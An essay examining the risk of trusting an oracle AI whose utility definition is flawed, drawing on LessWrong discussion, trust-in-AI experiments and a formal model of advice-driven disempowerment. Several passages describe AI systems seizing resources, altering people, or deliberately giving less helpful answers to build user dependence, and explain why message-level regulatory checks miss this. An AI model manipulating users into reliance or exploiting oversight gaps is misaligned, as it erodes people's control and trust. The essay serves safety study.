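# Trusting an oracle AI's advice on maximising human utility when the definition of utility is flawed

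## What is the scenario, and what must be true for it to happen?

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions, which people read before deciding what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong. *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes building oracles as a frequent suggestion for avoiding the dangers of very capable AI. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued for the idea in a conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). He said that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the result instead of acting on it.

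Suppose the designers build an oracle that answers correctly for years, and people come to trust it. They then ask it how to maximise human utility, roughly how to make things go as well as possible for people, and they follow its advice. The oracle bases that advice on a definition of human utility that contains a mistake nobody has noticed.

### A move in a game

This scenario comes from a comment by the LessWrong user prase in March 2011, under a post titled *The Friendly AI Game*. "Friendly AI" was the forum's term for an AI whose goals are good for people. In the game, one player would propose a utility function for a superhuman AI, and the others would explain how an AI built around it would bring about something hideous. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better, and the AI chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the highest number.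 One player reminded another that, in the usual mathematical treatment, the number is assigned to a whole possible future, not to each moment of it. According to the post, the game would be fun, would show that the problem is hard, and had a small chance of producing a proposal that holds up, though failure to break a proposal would not prove it safe.

One player proposed an oracle whose "only desire is to provide the correct answer to yes or no questions" written in a formal language. Several replies described how it might pursue correct answers by means its builders never wanted. In one, the oracle converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle a hard question. In another, it alters people so that they ask easy questions as fast as possible. A third describes a dictatorship, open or secret, in which people breed to the edge of starvation and ask the oracle simple questions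 five times a day as a near-religious duty.

The comment by prase left the desire alone and offered three short stories in which the oracle does nothing except answer. A villain asks how to destroy the world and follows the instructions. A philosopher asks for the meaning of life, and the answer persuades most people that life is worthless. In the last story the oracle has earned so much trust that people add a way of asking it less formal questions, "how to maximise human utility" among them, and then do as it advises. A mistake in the definition of human utility has slipped through the safety checks, which prase called unfortunate but not surprising. (Fiction got to the dangers of a helpful answering machine much earlier: another player pointed to "A Logic Named Joe", a short story of 1946.)

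In that last story, people have to change the oracle before they can ask their question, and the change introduces the mistake. An oracle that accepts only formal questions needs no definition of human utility of its own, because the questioner must define every term. Once it accepts questions in ordinary language, something has to supply the meaning of "human utility". The restriction to yes-or-no answers matters much less than the restriction to formal language, because anyone can get a whole text from a yes-or-no oracle by asking whether the text's first binary digit is a 1, then its second, and so on. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits each, takes 16,000 questions.

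### A correct answer from a wrong definition

Two different utility functions appear in the story. One belongs to the oracle and scores its answers by whether they are correct. The other is the statement of human utility, written or learned, that the oracle works from when it gives advice; the name for it here will be the utility definition. A specification error is a difference between the utility definition and what people value. The oracle can do perfectly by its own standard while the utility definition is wrong. (Whether a machine clever enough for the job would also grasp what people meant by the question is a separate dispute.)

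A little notation separates the two parts of the advice. Write *p*(*o* | *a*) for the probability of outcome *o* if people take action *a*. Write *U*(*o*) for the number that the utility definition gives to that outcome, and *V*(*o*) for what the outcome is worth by people's actual values. *V* is an idealisation, since it treats what people value as something that a single number can express. The oracle recommends the action with the highest value of

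Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

whereas people want the action with the highest value of the same sum with *V* in place of *U*. The specification error is the gap between *U* and *V*. Whether the oracle's predictions come true depends on *p* alone.

In a simple example, a government is choosing among three plans, and an oracle knows exactly what each would lead to. The definition of utility scores the plans at 70, 75 and 90, but by people's own values they are worth 70, 72 and 20. The oracle recommends the third plan. Everything it predicted about that plan happens, and people end up far worse off than they would have under either of the others. Checking the oracle's forecasts against events would not reveal the flaw in the definition.

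### Predictors, question-answerers and advisers

Whether an oracle needs a definition of utility depends on what people ask it. A taxonomy published by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey and summarised on LessWrong, includes three kinds of system with no goals of their own. A predictor takes a body of data and gives probabilities for future data. A question-answerer gathers data from the world and computes the answer to a question. An adviser computes the answer to an informal question about what people ought to do. According to the summary, it may be hard to tell a question-answerer from an adviser. In prase's story, for example, the same machine becomes an adviser when people change the question.

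In this taxonomy, advisers are "FAI-complete", meaning that getting one right is as hard as building friendly AI. The summary gives no argument for this claim about advisers, but it gives one for oracles that have goals. Such an oracle can deeply affect the world just by taking questions and giving answers, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals. Ensuring that takes a full specification of human values, and anyone who had one could build a friendly AI directly. Advisers face the same difficulty because a system that tells people what they ought to do must rank the possible outcomes, and a ranking that is right for every question amounts to a full account of what people value.

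An adviser needs a full account of human utility to give good advice on every question, but narrow questions require much less. Choosing between two drugs for high blood pressure, for example, takes only a few agreed aims. An adviser without a full account can still answer any question, because any ranking of outcomes, right or wrong, yields a recommendation. The scenario depends on this. "How do we maximise human utility?" is about the broadest question anyone could ask, so it requires the most from the definition of utility, yet a machine with a poor definition will still return a plan.

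### Earlier and later worries about oracles

Most of the literature on oracles is about dangers other than a flawed definition of utility. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) replied to people who thought an oracle would need no goals. He argued that a machine needs at least the goal of answering if it is to find the right answer among an enormous number of wrong ones, and that this goal leads to the subgoals of choosing efficient strategies, acquiring information and improving its own code. He thought optimisation this powerful would be frightening to be near, even in a machine that "only" answered questions. He did not trust confinement either, because the people the machine talked to "are not secure systems".

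According to LessWrong's summary, *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews physical confinement, ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming an AI to do nothing except answer questions, and the psychological weaknesses an oracle could exploit in its users. It cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than AI systems that are free to act.

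In prase's story, the harm occurs even if the oracle reports exactly what it has computed and follows every instruction. The oracle need not manipulate its users, escape or seize resources, which are the typical dangers in these works. Better confinement and a guarantee of honesty would therefore not prevent the scenario.

Two other remarks in *Dreams of Friendliness* come closer to this scenario. Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would think about the consequences of its answers and care about them as people do, so that it would warn people who stood to lose anything of value. An oracle with a flawed utility definition could at best warn of the losses its definition counts. He was also uneasy about people directing powers they could not have invented, and compared them to politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they could not have designed.

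### Is this only the general problem of friendly AI?

Another player, AlexMennen, objected that an unnoticed mistake in the definition of human utility is "the main difficulty behind friendly AI in general", and that prase had not named a specific way for the oracle to go wrong. He had a point under the rules of *The Friendly AI Game*, because a player who may always answer "and the definition contains a mistake" can defeat any proposal without learning anything about it.

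prase conceded this at once. The comment had aimed only to show that an AI limited to communication is not thereby safe; there might be thousands of specific ways for it to fail, and prase supplied one, in which most people believe the oracle and impose a compulsory happiness on the rest.

I think the concession went slightly too far. AlexMennen was right about where the harm starts, since the same wrong definition would ruin an AI that acted for itself. But in this scenario the harm also depends on people's consent. A self-acting AI with a wrong goal carries out its plan whether or not anyone agrees, whereas the adviser's plan isn't carried out until people accept it and commit their own laws, money and labour to it. As a commenter under Yudkowsky's post observed, an oracle can obviously act on the world through its advice. The need for consent is also a safeguard that a self-acting AI lacks,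 because people can read the plan and refuse. The scenario adds a reason to doubt that they would refuse, since the adviser has already given them years of good answers.

People can also consent to a plan without understanding it. The players discussed a similar problem with a different proposal, an AI that does nothing its designer would disapprove of. One player imagined a plan with ten thousand small changes to the world, each harmless alone but some catastrophic in combination. The designer could judge only a summary of such a plan, and the player argued that an AI that knew which details were morally important enough to include would not need an overseer. ArisKatsaris disagreed, giving the example of a waitress who doesn't know whether a customer is allergic but mentions, just in case, that the ice cream contains crushed peanuts. An adviser could likewise mention a detail without knowing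 how much it matters. That is a good reply if something prompts the adviser to mention the detail, but an adviser that decides what to mention using the same utility definition that produced the plan will tend to leave out whatever the definition wrongly ignores.

The scenario assumes an AI that can only answer questions. *What's the Problem with Oracular AIs* describes how competition tempts builders to move from bare answers to free text, then conversation, then a few ways of acting directly. The leading systems of 2026 run code and operate other software, so a pure oracle is now a special case.

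### The five conditions

For the story to end as prase told it, five things have to be true together.

1. A good record. The oracle has answered correctly for years, on matters where people could find out whether it was right. Without this nobody would bring it the large question.
2. Lapsed checking. Checking means testing an answer by some means independent of the oracle before acting on it. People have given this up, or do it so lightly that bad advice passes.
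3. A question about goals. People ask the oracle what they ought to do, where before they asked what is or will be the case.
4. An unnoticed specification error. The utility definition departs from what people value, nobody has seen it, and the departure changes the advice. Many errors would not. In the example of the three plans, take away the plan that scores 90, and the flawed definition picks the plan that is also best by people's own values.
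5. Large-scale action before correction. People carry out the plan so widely, so fast or so irreversibly that they do the damage before anyone can put it right.

The catastrophe happens only if all five of these conditions hold, which makes it seem unlikely. If each had an independent 50% chance of holding, all five would hold one time in 32.

These conditions are not independent. A good record gives people a reason to stop checking the oracle's answers and encourages them to ask it larger questions. Once they stop checking, an error is more likely to stay hidden and a plan is more likely to go ahead at full scale. prase's comment describes these links in a couple of sentences without evidence for any of them, so their strength has not been shown. The presence of an error in the utility definition does not depend on the record, because years of correct answers to factual questions never test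 that definition.

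## Why would people stop checking a reliable adviser?

Checking an answer takes time, money or expertise, and people who check every answer from an adviser that is nearly always right will rarely find a mistake. At some point it makes sense for them to stop. A short calculation shows roughly when, and also shows that they should start checking again before they act on advice about maximising human utility.

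### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a check costs *k*, that a wrong answer would cost *L* if people acted on it, and that the check catches a wrong answer with probability *d*. Let *p*, on its own, stand for the probability that the answer is wrong. A check then saves *d* · *p* · *L* on average, so it pays as long as

*d* · *p* · *L* > *k*.

The oracle's record affects *p*. People who start out knowing nothing about the oracle might treat every error rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so a long run of right answers makes a high error rate very unlikely. Averaging over all the error rates, each weighted by that chance, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next answer is wrong. That is 1 in 2 before the oracle answers anything, 1 in 10 after 8 verified right answers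 and 1 in 100 after 98.

Suppose a check never misses an error (*d* = 1) and takes one hour, while acting on a wrong answer wastes 1,000 hours. Checking the first answer saves 500 hours on average. After 998 verified answers without an error, a check saves one hour on average, exactly as long as it takes. At *n* = 999, it takes more time than it saves.

People who start with a firmer opinion should check for longer. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses the same kind of formula as a benchmark for how people should revise their trust in an AI. In this formula, the starting opinion counts as a certain number of observed answers. A uniform prior is a starting opinion of one half that counts as two answers. If it counted as ten, the paper's default when there is no usable estimate for a person, the break-even point in the example would rise from 998 answers to 4,990.

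Higher stakes should restart the checking. After 999 right answers *p* is 1/1,001, so a perfect one-hour check pays again whenever an error would waste more than 1,001 hours. If an error would waste a million hours, the check saves about 999 hours for the one it costs. A record that excuses people from checking routine answers therefore does not excuse them from checking a plan for all of humanity. (In prase's story people also alter the oracle before they ask, so part of the record belongs to a different machine, and it is a further question whether a record on facts says anything about advice on goals.)

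Checking may still not be worthwhile if the only available checks are poor. Suppose the million-hour question is so hard to verify that a check would catch only one error in 1,000. The check now saves 0.999 hours on average and takes one hour. By this rule, people could be right not to check the most important answer they have ever received. They would not be right to act on it, though, because the rule leaves out the options of looking for a better check or doing nothing.

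Weak checks also make an adviser's record look better than it is. Suppose 998 answers have all passed checks that catch only one error in ten. The chance of an error is then about 1 in 100, not the 1 in 1,000 it would be if the checks caught every error. Programmers seem to make this mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who assume that an AI system's code is correct because it passes its unit tests, small automatic tests of separate parts of a program.

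An answer counts towards *n* only if a check or later events have verified it. If people stop checking and events don't settle any more answers, *p* stays at 1/1,001 however many years pass. People who counted another 100,000 unchecked answers as successes would put *p* at about 1 in 101,000, and would skip checks on questions with a hundred times more at stake than the verified record justifies. The rule also understates the value of an occasional check, because it counts only the benefit for the answer being checked and leaves out what people learn about the oracle.

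Confidence can grow without any verification. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes two studies in which people planned events such as a camping trip, with advice from ChatGPT available. The second study randomly assigned which of its 300 participants would receive the advice, and those who did became more confident both in the AI and in themselves. They rated their confidence just after submitting a plan, when they had only their own impression of it to go on. The researchers had deleted a key step from every piece of advice. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step, even though the first study offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan.

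### Four experiments on trust and feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how an adviser's record affects people's reliance on it, in four preregistered experiments. Each participant first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their own confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

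In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time ("helpful"), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful"). After each conversation, some participants received ground-truth feedback, meaning that they learned from a source other than the adviser whether their answer was right. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of people who then adopted its answer.

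| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations) | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (conversations) | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (AI adviser) | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 (human adviser) | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

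When people got feedback, they relied more on an adviser that had been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, and people relied on an adviser that had been wrong all four times about as much as on one that had been right all four times. The 10-point gap in the fourth row is small enough to be chance.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the contrast between them could have come from differences between the students. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also gave the adviser the harder task of talking people out of the correct answer they felt surest of. Some students saw a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer people, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a helpful source and 6% followed an unhelpful one.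 Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers recruited from among the participants and given the same instructions. Across all five conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see past behaviour as a better guide to future behaviour in a machine than in a person, or that the human advisers undermined their good record with poor explanations, since many knew little about the questions.

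In Experiment 1, a previously helpful adviser that argued for a false answer persuaded people in 96% of trials. There were only 24 trials, and the researchers had picked questions on which people were very unsure, with an average confidence of 21%. By the formula above, an adviser with four right answers out of four has a 5 in 6 chance of being right again, so people with almost no confidence in their own answer had good reason to switch. The 96% shows how vulnerable sensible people are when a good adviser is wrong, but it is weak evidence that they were careless. The 67% in Experiment 3 is similarly weak evidence of carelessness, because feedback had just shown those students that they were wrong on two of four answers they had felt sure of.

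Following the unhelpful adviser in Experiment 1 is harder to defend. Feedback had exposed four of the adviser's errors in a row, and people rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 in a survey afterwards, yet it still persuaded 61% of them to switch answers, when roughly 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 2, people judged that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the other two, but they were no more easily persuaded by it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer on one question but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

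These experiments measured whether people follow an adviser, not whether they would check its advice. The researchers excluded anyone who admitted to consulting outside sources, so participants could test the advice only by drawing on their own knowledge and arguing with the AI. Even these checks required some confidence. Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth gave the AI almost no advantage when people were 50% sure of their own answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when they were 90% sure. People who described themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than the rest.

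### Does trust build up slowly?

In prase's story the oracle earns people's trust over years. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance on an AI adviser was mostly high from the first conversation and fell only when people saw evidence of error. Jones and colleagues had expected participants to be wary at first and grow more trusting as the adviser proved itself. In Experiment 4, which was planned in advance to test whether trust grows this way, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 90% in the last, after a helpful record. That rise was too small to distinguish from chance. In Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, the AI's persuasiveness neither rose nor fell steadily.

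In Experiment 1, however, the helpful adviser's success rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth, which seems to contradict this. The comparison was exploratory and counted only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. That happened in two of the first four conversations, so each percentage rests on about half of the 42 people in the group, and the rise amounts to about three people. Experiment 4 gives weak evidence of a real effect of a similar size. In an exploratory comparison that made true and false answers equally likely at both points, the AI's success rose from 74% with no record to 90% after a helpful one, a narrowly statistically significant difference.

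The two findings are compatible if a good record adds a little to trust that is already high, while errors take away a lot. The mixed adviser in Experiment 1 fell from 77% to 54% over the same four conversations. This is evidence against trust building up gradually, but it makes the scenario easier to reach. People would trust the oracle as long as nobody had caught it in a mistake, even without years of right answers. It also wouldn't have to word its messages to increase people's reliance, which is a separate mechanism.

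Feedback may also have less effect than these experiments suggest. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how accurate it would be in future. In 67.3% of cases the estimate did not change. Some of those people may have changed their minds by too little to report, which would be reasonable because one more success should barely shift a firm opinion. When the estimates did change, they changed on average by almost as much as the benchmark formula requires.

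Repeated bad advice can reduce trust. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation, and asked how far they trusted each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. In 30 of the 40, the answer was wrong and the explanation was misleading. Average trust fell from 4.9 near the start to 4.5 near the end. That is a small decline given how often the AI was wrong, and average trust was still above the scale's midpoint of 4.

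Fan and colleagues also report a much steeper fall in trust after runs of "detected" errors, to nearly 2 after ten in a row. But they counted an error as detected when a person gave it a trust rating of 3 or less, so the fall partly reflects people who give low ratings continuing to give them. In the scenario, the misleading advice comes once, after years of good advice, so there would be no series of bad answers to make people suspicious.

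### Complacency, then and now

People often watch an automatic system less closely because it usually works. Researchers who study how operators work with machines call this automation complacency, and the concern is much older than language models. Colombatto and colleagues recount research from the 1990s and 2000s which found that people decide whether to rely on an automatic system by weighing their confidence in it against their confidence in themselves. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied on computers too little, known as algorithm aversion, and others in which they relied on them too much.

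The best recent evidence from outside the laboratory concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks and ask for permission along the way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them.

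In a test with 1,053 paid programmers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and only 13.6% blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Because each tester saw only one, the drop comes from comparing different people, not from following anyone's attention over time. The environment was also artificial, and a mistake would not have damaged anything of the testers' own. Anthropic published the results in support of its own product, an automatic check that replaces human approval and that blocked 89% of the same commands.

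Even with those reservations, the test shows a weakness in the checking rule. The rule tells people to start checking again when the stakes rise, but people who have stopped reading requests will not see that the stakes have risen. Someone who asks an oracle how to maximise human utility at least knows that the stakes are high. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its single commands, which is somewhat encouraging because an oracle's advice is more like a plan. But users can reject a plan because they dislike it, without having found a mistake in it.

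Whether experienced users supervise less depends on what counts as supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a usage study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's data that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". That is a fair reading, but users interrupt only when they notice something, so the interruption rate doesn't measure the errors they miss, which are the ones that matter here.

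Users' own accounts are mixed as well. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 25.2% of survey respondents said that their attention to agents was limited or had declined over time. One interviewee described paying less attention as permission requests became familiar. Others varied their supervision with the risk and complexity of the task, much as the checking rule recommends. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that people supervised less when little was at stake or time was short, often on purpose. But some realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention, so they could not correct the lapse at the time.

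Competition can also discourage checking. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that people who do not use AI tools will fall behind those who do. Similarly, if a firm's rivals act on the oracle's advice immediately, an hour spent verifying it costs the firm an hour's wages and also puts it behind them. This raises *k* in the rule, even though the check itself has not changed.

### From minutes to years

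A laboratory study that lasts an hour cannot show how years of using an oracle would affect people's checking. Jones and colleagues point out that their participants had five short conversations in one sitting, with no payment for correct answers, whereas real use can involve hundreds of conversations over months or years. People with their own money or health at stake might check more. They would also have time to see some of the advice fail, or to hear about failures from others.

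Long use could also reduce checking in other ways. A person who stops verifying a certain kind of answer may gradually forget how to do it, which lowers *d*, and new staff may never learn. The adviser may change too. Jones and colleagues switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Someone who has relied on the same AI service for years has probably dealt with several different models, each with its own error rate, and may be judging the latest one by its predecessors' record.

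The experiments also lack an adviser as reliable as the oracle in the story. Jones and colleagues could create a perfect record over four answers, but not over thousands, and Fan and colleagues made most of their answers wrong. It remains unknown how people would treat a system that they had used for ten years without catching an error. All of these studies tested individuals, whereas a government considering a plan to maximise human utility would have auditors, political opponents and journalists, some of whom would gain by finding a flaw even if everyone else had stopped looking.

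## Can a system that only gives advice gain control as people rely on it?

A person who has stopped checking an adviser's answers can still refuse to follow them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that being free to refuse any single answer does not make the adviser safe over a whole relationship. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. A year later the driver follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route alone, although the driver's goals never changed.

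Oberman models this worry mathematically, with an adviser whose own messages change how much a person relies on it. In the model, the adviser can gain a great deal of control, and some popular safeguards do not prevent it. But only part of the model applies to prase's story, because the model's adviser benefits when people depend on it and the oracle in the story has no such motive.

### How reliance grows

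One of the model's two equations describes how the world moves. In each round the adviser sends a message *m*, and the world passes from its present state *x* to a next state *x*′. The probability of each next state is

(1 − *ε*) · *T*₀(*x*′ | *x*) + *ε* · *D*(*x*′ | *x*, *m*).

*T*₀ gives the probabilities if the person acts as they would have without the adviser, and *D* gives the probabilities if the person follows the message. The weight *ε* is reliance, the share of the person's decisions that follow the advice. At *ε* = 0 the person ignores the adviser, and at *ε* = 1 the adviser in effect acts through the person.

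The other equation gives the level of reliance in the next round:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*) · *ε* + *η*(*m*) · (1 − *ε*).

Here *δ* is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and *η*(*m*) is how strongly the message *m* builds new reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high *η*. The factor (1 − *ε*) is the share of decisions the person still makes alone, so reliance grows more slowly as that share shrinks.

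If every message builds reliance with the same strength *η*, reliance settles where growth equals fading. That happens when *η* · (1 − *ε*) = *δ* · *ε*, which gives

*ε* = *η*/(*η* + *δ*).

With *η* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, for example, a person who starts out ignoring the adviser follows more than half of its advice after nine rounds and about two-thirds in the long run. If reliance does not fade, it climbs towards 1.

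Oberman calls this equation a caricature. One important simplification is that the growth of reliance doesn't depend on whether the advice is good, so giving bad advice doesn't reduce the adviser's influence. But in experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned that an AI adviser had been wrong became much less likely to follow it. Oberman deliberately leaves out this effect to prove guarantees that hold regardless of the quality of the advice. The equation is therefore most realistic where people get no feedback on the advice they follow.

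### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. This guaranteed value is the best result the person can secure, at a given level of reliance, if they choose a way of acting and the adviser then sends whichever messages make it turn out worst. The measure therefore counts influence that the adviser has but does not use. Oberman takes this idea from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does.

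The model's central result is that relying more on an adviser never raises the guaranteed value and usually lowers it, whatever the person wants. Suppose people follow one adviser in 30% of their decisions and another in 50%. The more trusted adviser can reproduce everything the less trusted one does. It sends the same messages 60% of the time, which accounts for 30% of decisions, and otherwise tells people to do what they already planned. It could instead use the remaining messages to do harm, so the worst it can do is at least as bad as the worst the less trusted adviser can do.

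This argument assumes that for anything the person could do, the adviser has some message, or random mixture of messages, that recommends exactly that. Oberman calls this the echo assumption. Without it, the person's reliance can work against the adviser. In Oberman's example, an adviser can only say "do B" but earns approval when the person does A, so the more obedient the person is, the less approval it earns. The assumption is realistic for a language model, which can recommend anything a person can put into words.

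There is also a limit on how much guaranteed value a person can lose. If each round is worth between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

*ε*/(1 − *γ*)².

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each round relative to the one before. A value near 1 means the distant future counts for a lot, and 1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly the number of rounds that matter. This number appears twice in the bound because advice can divert the person in any of those rounds, and a single diversion can spoil all the rounds that follow. With *γ* = 0.9, the most a person could obtain is 10, and the bound on the loss is 5 if they follow the advice in only 5% of decisions.

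The bound holds because the person can always follow their own best plan in the decisions they still control. But once *ε* reaches 1 − *γ*, the bound is as large as the most the person could lose, so it no longer rules anything out. At *γ* = 0.99, this happens when the person follows 1% of the advice. The formula therefore offers almost no reassurance about a plan meant to shape the long-term future of humanity.

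People can lose guaranteed value without being worse off in practice. Oberman considers a benevolent adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen alone. That person's life goes exactly as well as before, but they could not fully protect themselves if the advice turned bad. People who rely on prase's oracle could be in much the same position for years, until they ask it about goals.

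### When building dependence pays

Oberman assumes that the adviser's reward is the user's approval, which gives it a reason to build reliance. In each round it can either answer as helpfully as possible or send a slightly less useful message that makes the user more dependent. The second kind of message lowers immediate approval by *c* but can raise approval later. Users who already rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, which adds *α* · *ε* to its approval in every round.

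In the paper's main example, *α* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.01, and reliance does not fade. Starting from zero reliance, one dependence-building message costs 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Without discounting it would repay its cost after ten rounds. With discounting, the later gains are worth *α* · *η* · *γ*/(1 − *γ*) in total, and they equal the cost when

*γ* = *c*/(*α* · *η* + *c*) = 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.909.

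An adviser less patient than the threshold does best by always answering helpfully. At *γ* = 0.95 the adviser is more patient than the threshold, and by sending the message it gives up 0.1 and gains 0.19.

Each further message of this kind earns less, because fewer independent decisions remain to win over. At *γ* = 0.95 the gain is 0.19 · (1 − *ε*), which falls to the cost of 0.1 when *ε* is about 0.47. The general formula for this stopping level is

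1 − *c* · (1 − *γ*)/(*α* · *η* · *γ*).

So the adviser's best strategy is to build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47% of its advice, and then to answer helpfully while keeping the influence it has gained. At *γ* = 0.99, it would keep building dependence until the person followed about 90% of its advice.

Fading makes the investment less attractive because the adviser has less time to recoup it. The threshold becomes *c*/(*α* · *η* + *c* · (1 − *δ*)). In the example, it reaches 1 if reliance fades by a tenth each round. At that rate or faster, building dependence is never worthwhile, however patient the adviser is.

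The length of the relationship can matter as much as patience. Suppose that *γ* is still 0.95 but reliance returns to zero at the end of every session. In a 15-round session, a dependence-building message in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 and gains it only 0.097 over the 14 later rounds. With 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102. The adviser therefore never builds dependence in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones.

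This switch has only a small effect at first. In a 16-round session, the best policy is to send exactly one dependence-building message, because a second would reduce approval overall. Reliance rises to 1% and then returns to zero. The example shows that an incentive can appear abruptly as sessions get longer, but the harm it leads to grows gradually.

Whether approval rises with reliance is an empirical question. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for each of these harms appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for these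 harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

This fits Oberman's assumption but doesn't establish it. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, and only ones that users chose to rate, whereas *α* describes how much more highly the same person would rate the same answer after coming to rely on the adviser. They point out that their finding could also reflect a lasting wish to defer.

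### Checks, caps and resets

Suppose a regulator tests an adviser before launch and finds that people currently ignore it. The regulator also requires that no single message change the probabilities of a person's next action by more than *ε*, the level of reliance at the time. By the first equation, no message can exceed this limit, because messages affect only the share *ε* of decisions. Every message therefore passes the test for as long as the system runs, even as *ε* rises.

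In the example with *γ* = 0.95, the person starts with a guaranteed value of 1 per round and ends with about 0.53, although no message broke the rule. With a more patient adviser, the loss can come arbitrarily close to total. Oberman concludes that the influence measured at launch gives no useful bound on the eventual loss unless the time horizon is known. This limits what a regulator can certify, but it does not imply that the loss will be large in every deployment.

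A stricter limit on each message would fail too, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was about to do. In prase's story, years of correct answers to factual questions would build reliance without any flattery. A regulator who also knew how fast reliance could grow could calculate an upper bound on it. For instance, if no message builds reliance with a strength above 0.01, the second equation implies that ten rounds can raise it from zero to at most 9.6%.

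A cap on reliance keeps it below a fixed level whatever the adviser says. This limits how much guaranteed value a person can lose through reliance, because the capped level replaces *ε* in the bound. However, an adviser that benefits from dependence still has a reason to increase that dependence up to the cap.

A reset returns reliance to a starting level after a set number of rounds. If the sessions between resets are short enough, the adviser has no reason to build dependence, because each session would end before it could make up what it lost by doing so. But a reset does not limit how much reliance can build up within a session if the adviser builds it anyway.

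Neither safeguard reverses actions people have already taken on the adviser's advice. Oberman shows this with a world that is either good or permanently bad, and an adviser that always steers towards the bad state. Under a cap of 5%, each round carries a 5% chance that a good world becomes permanently bad. After 14 rounds the chance that the world is still good is just under half, and after 90 rounds it is under 1%. Resets have the same weakness, because the adviser can rebuild some influence in every session and try again.

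The size of this loss depends on when it is measured. Discounted at *γ* = 0.9 from the day of launch, the expected loss under the cap is about 3.1 out of a possible 10, because most of the harm comes late and so counts for little. But people alive after 90 rounds would almost certainly have lost everything. The model has no safeguard that limits this later loss, and Oberman leaves the search for one open. The later loss also matters most in prase's story, where people carry out a single enormous plan and may be unable to reverse it.

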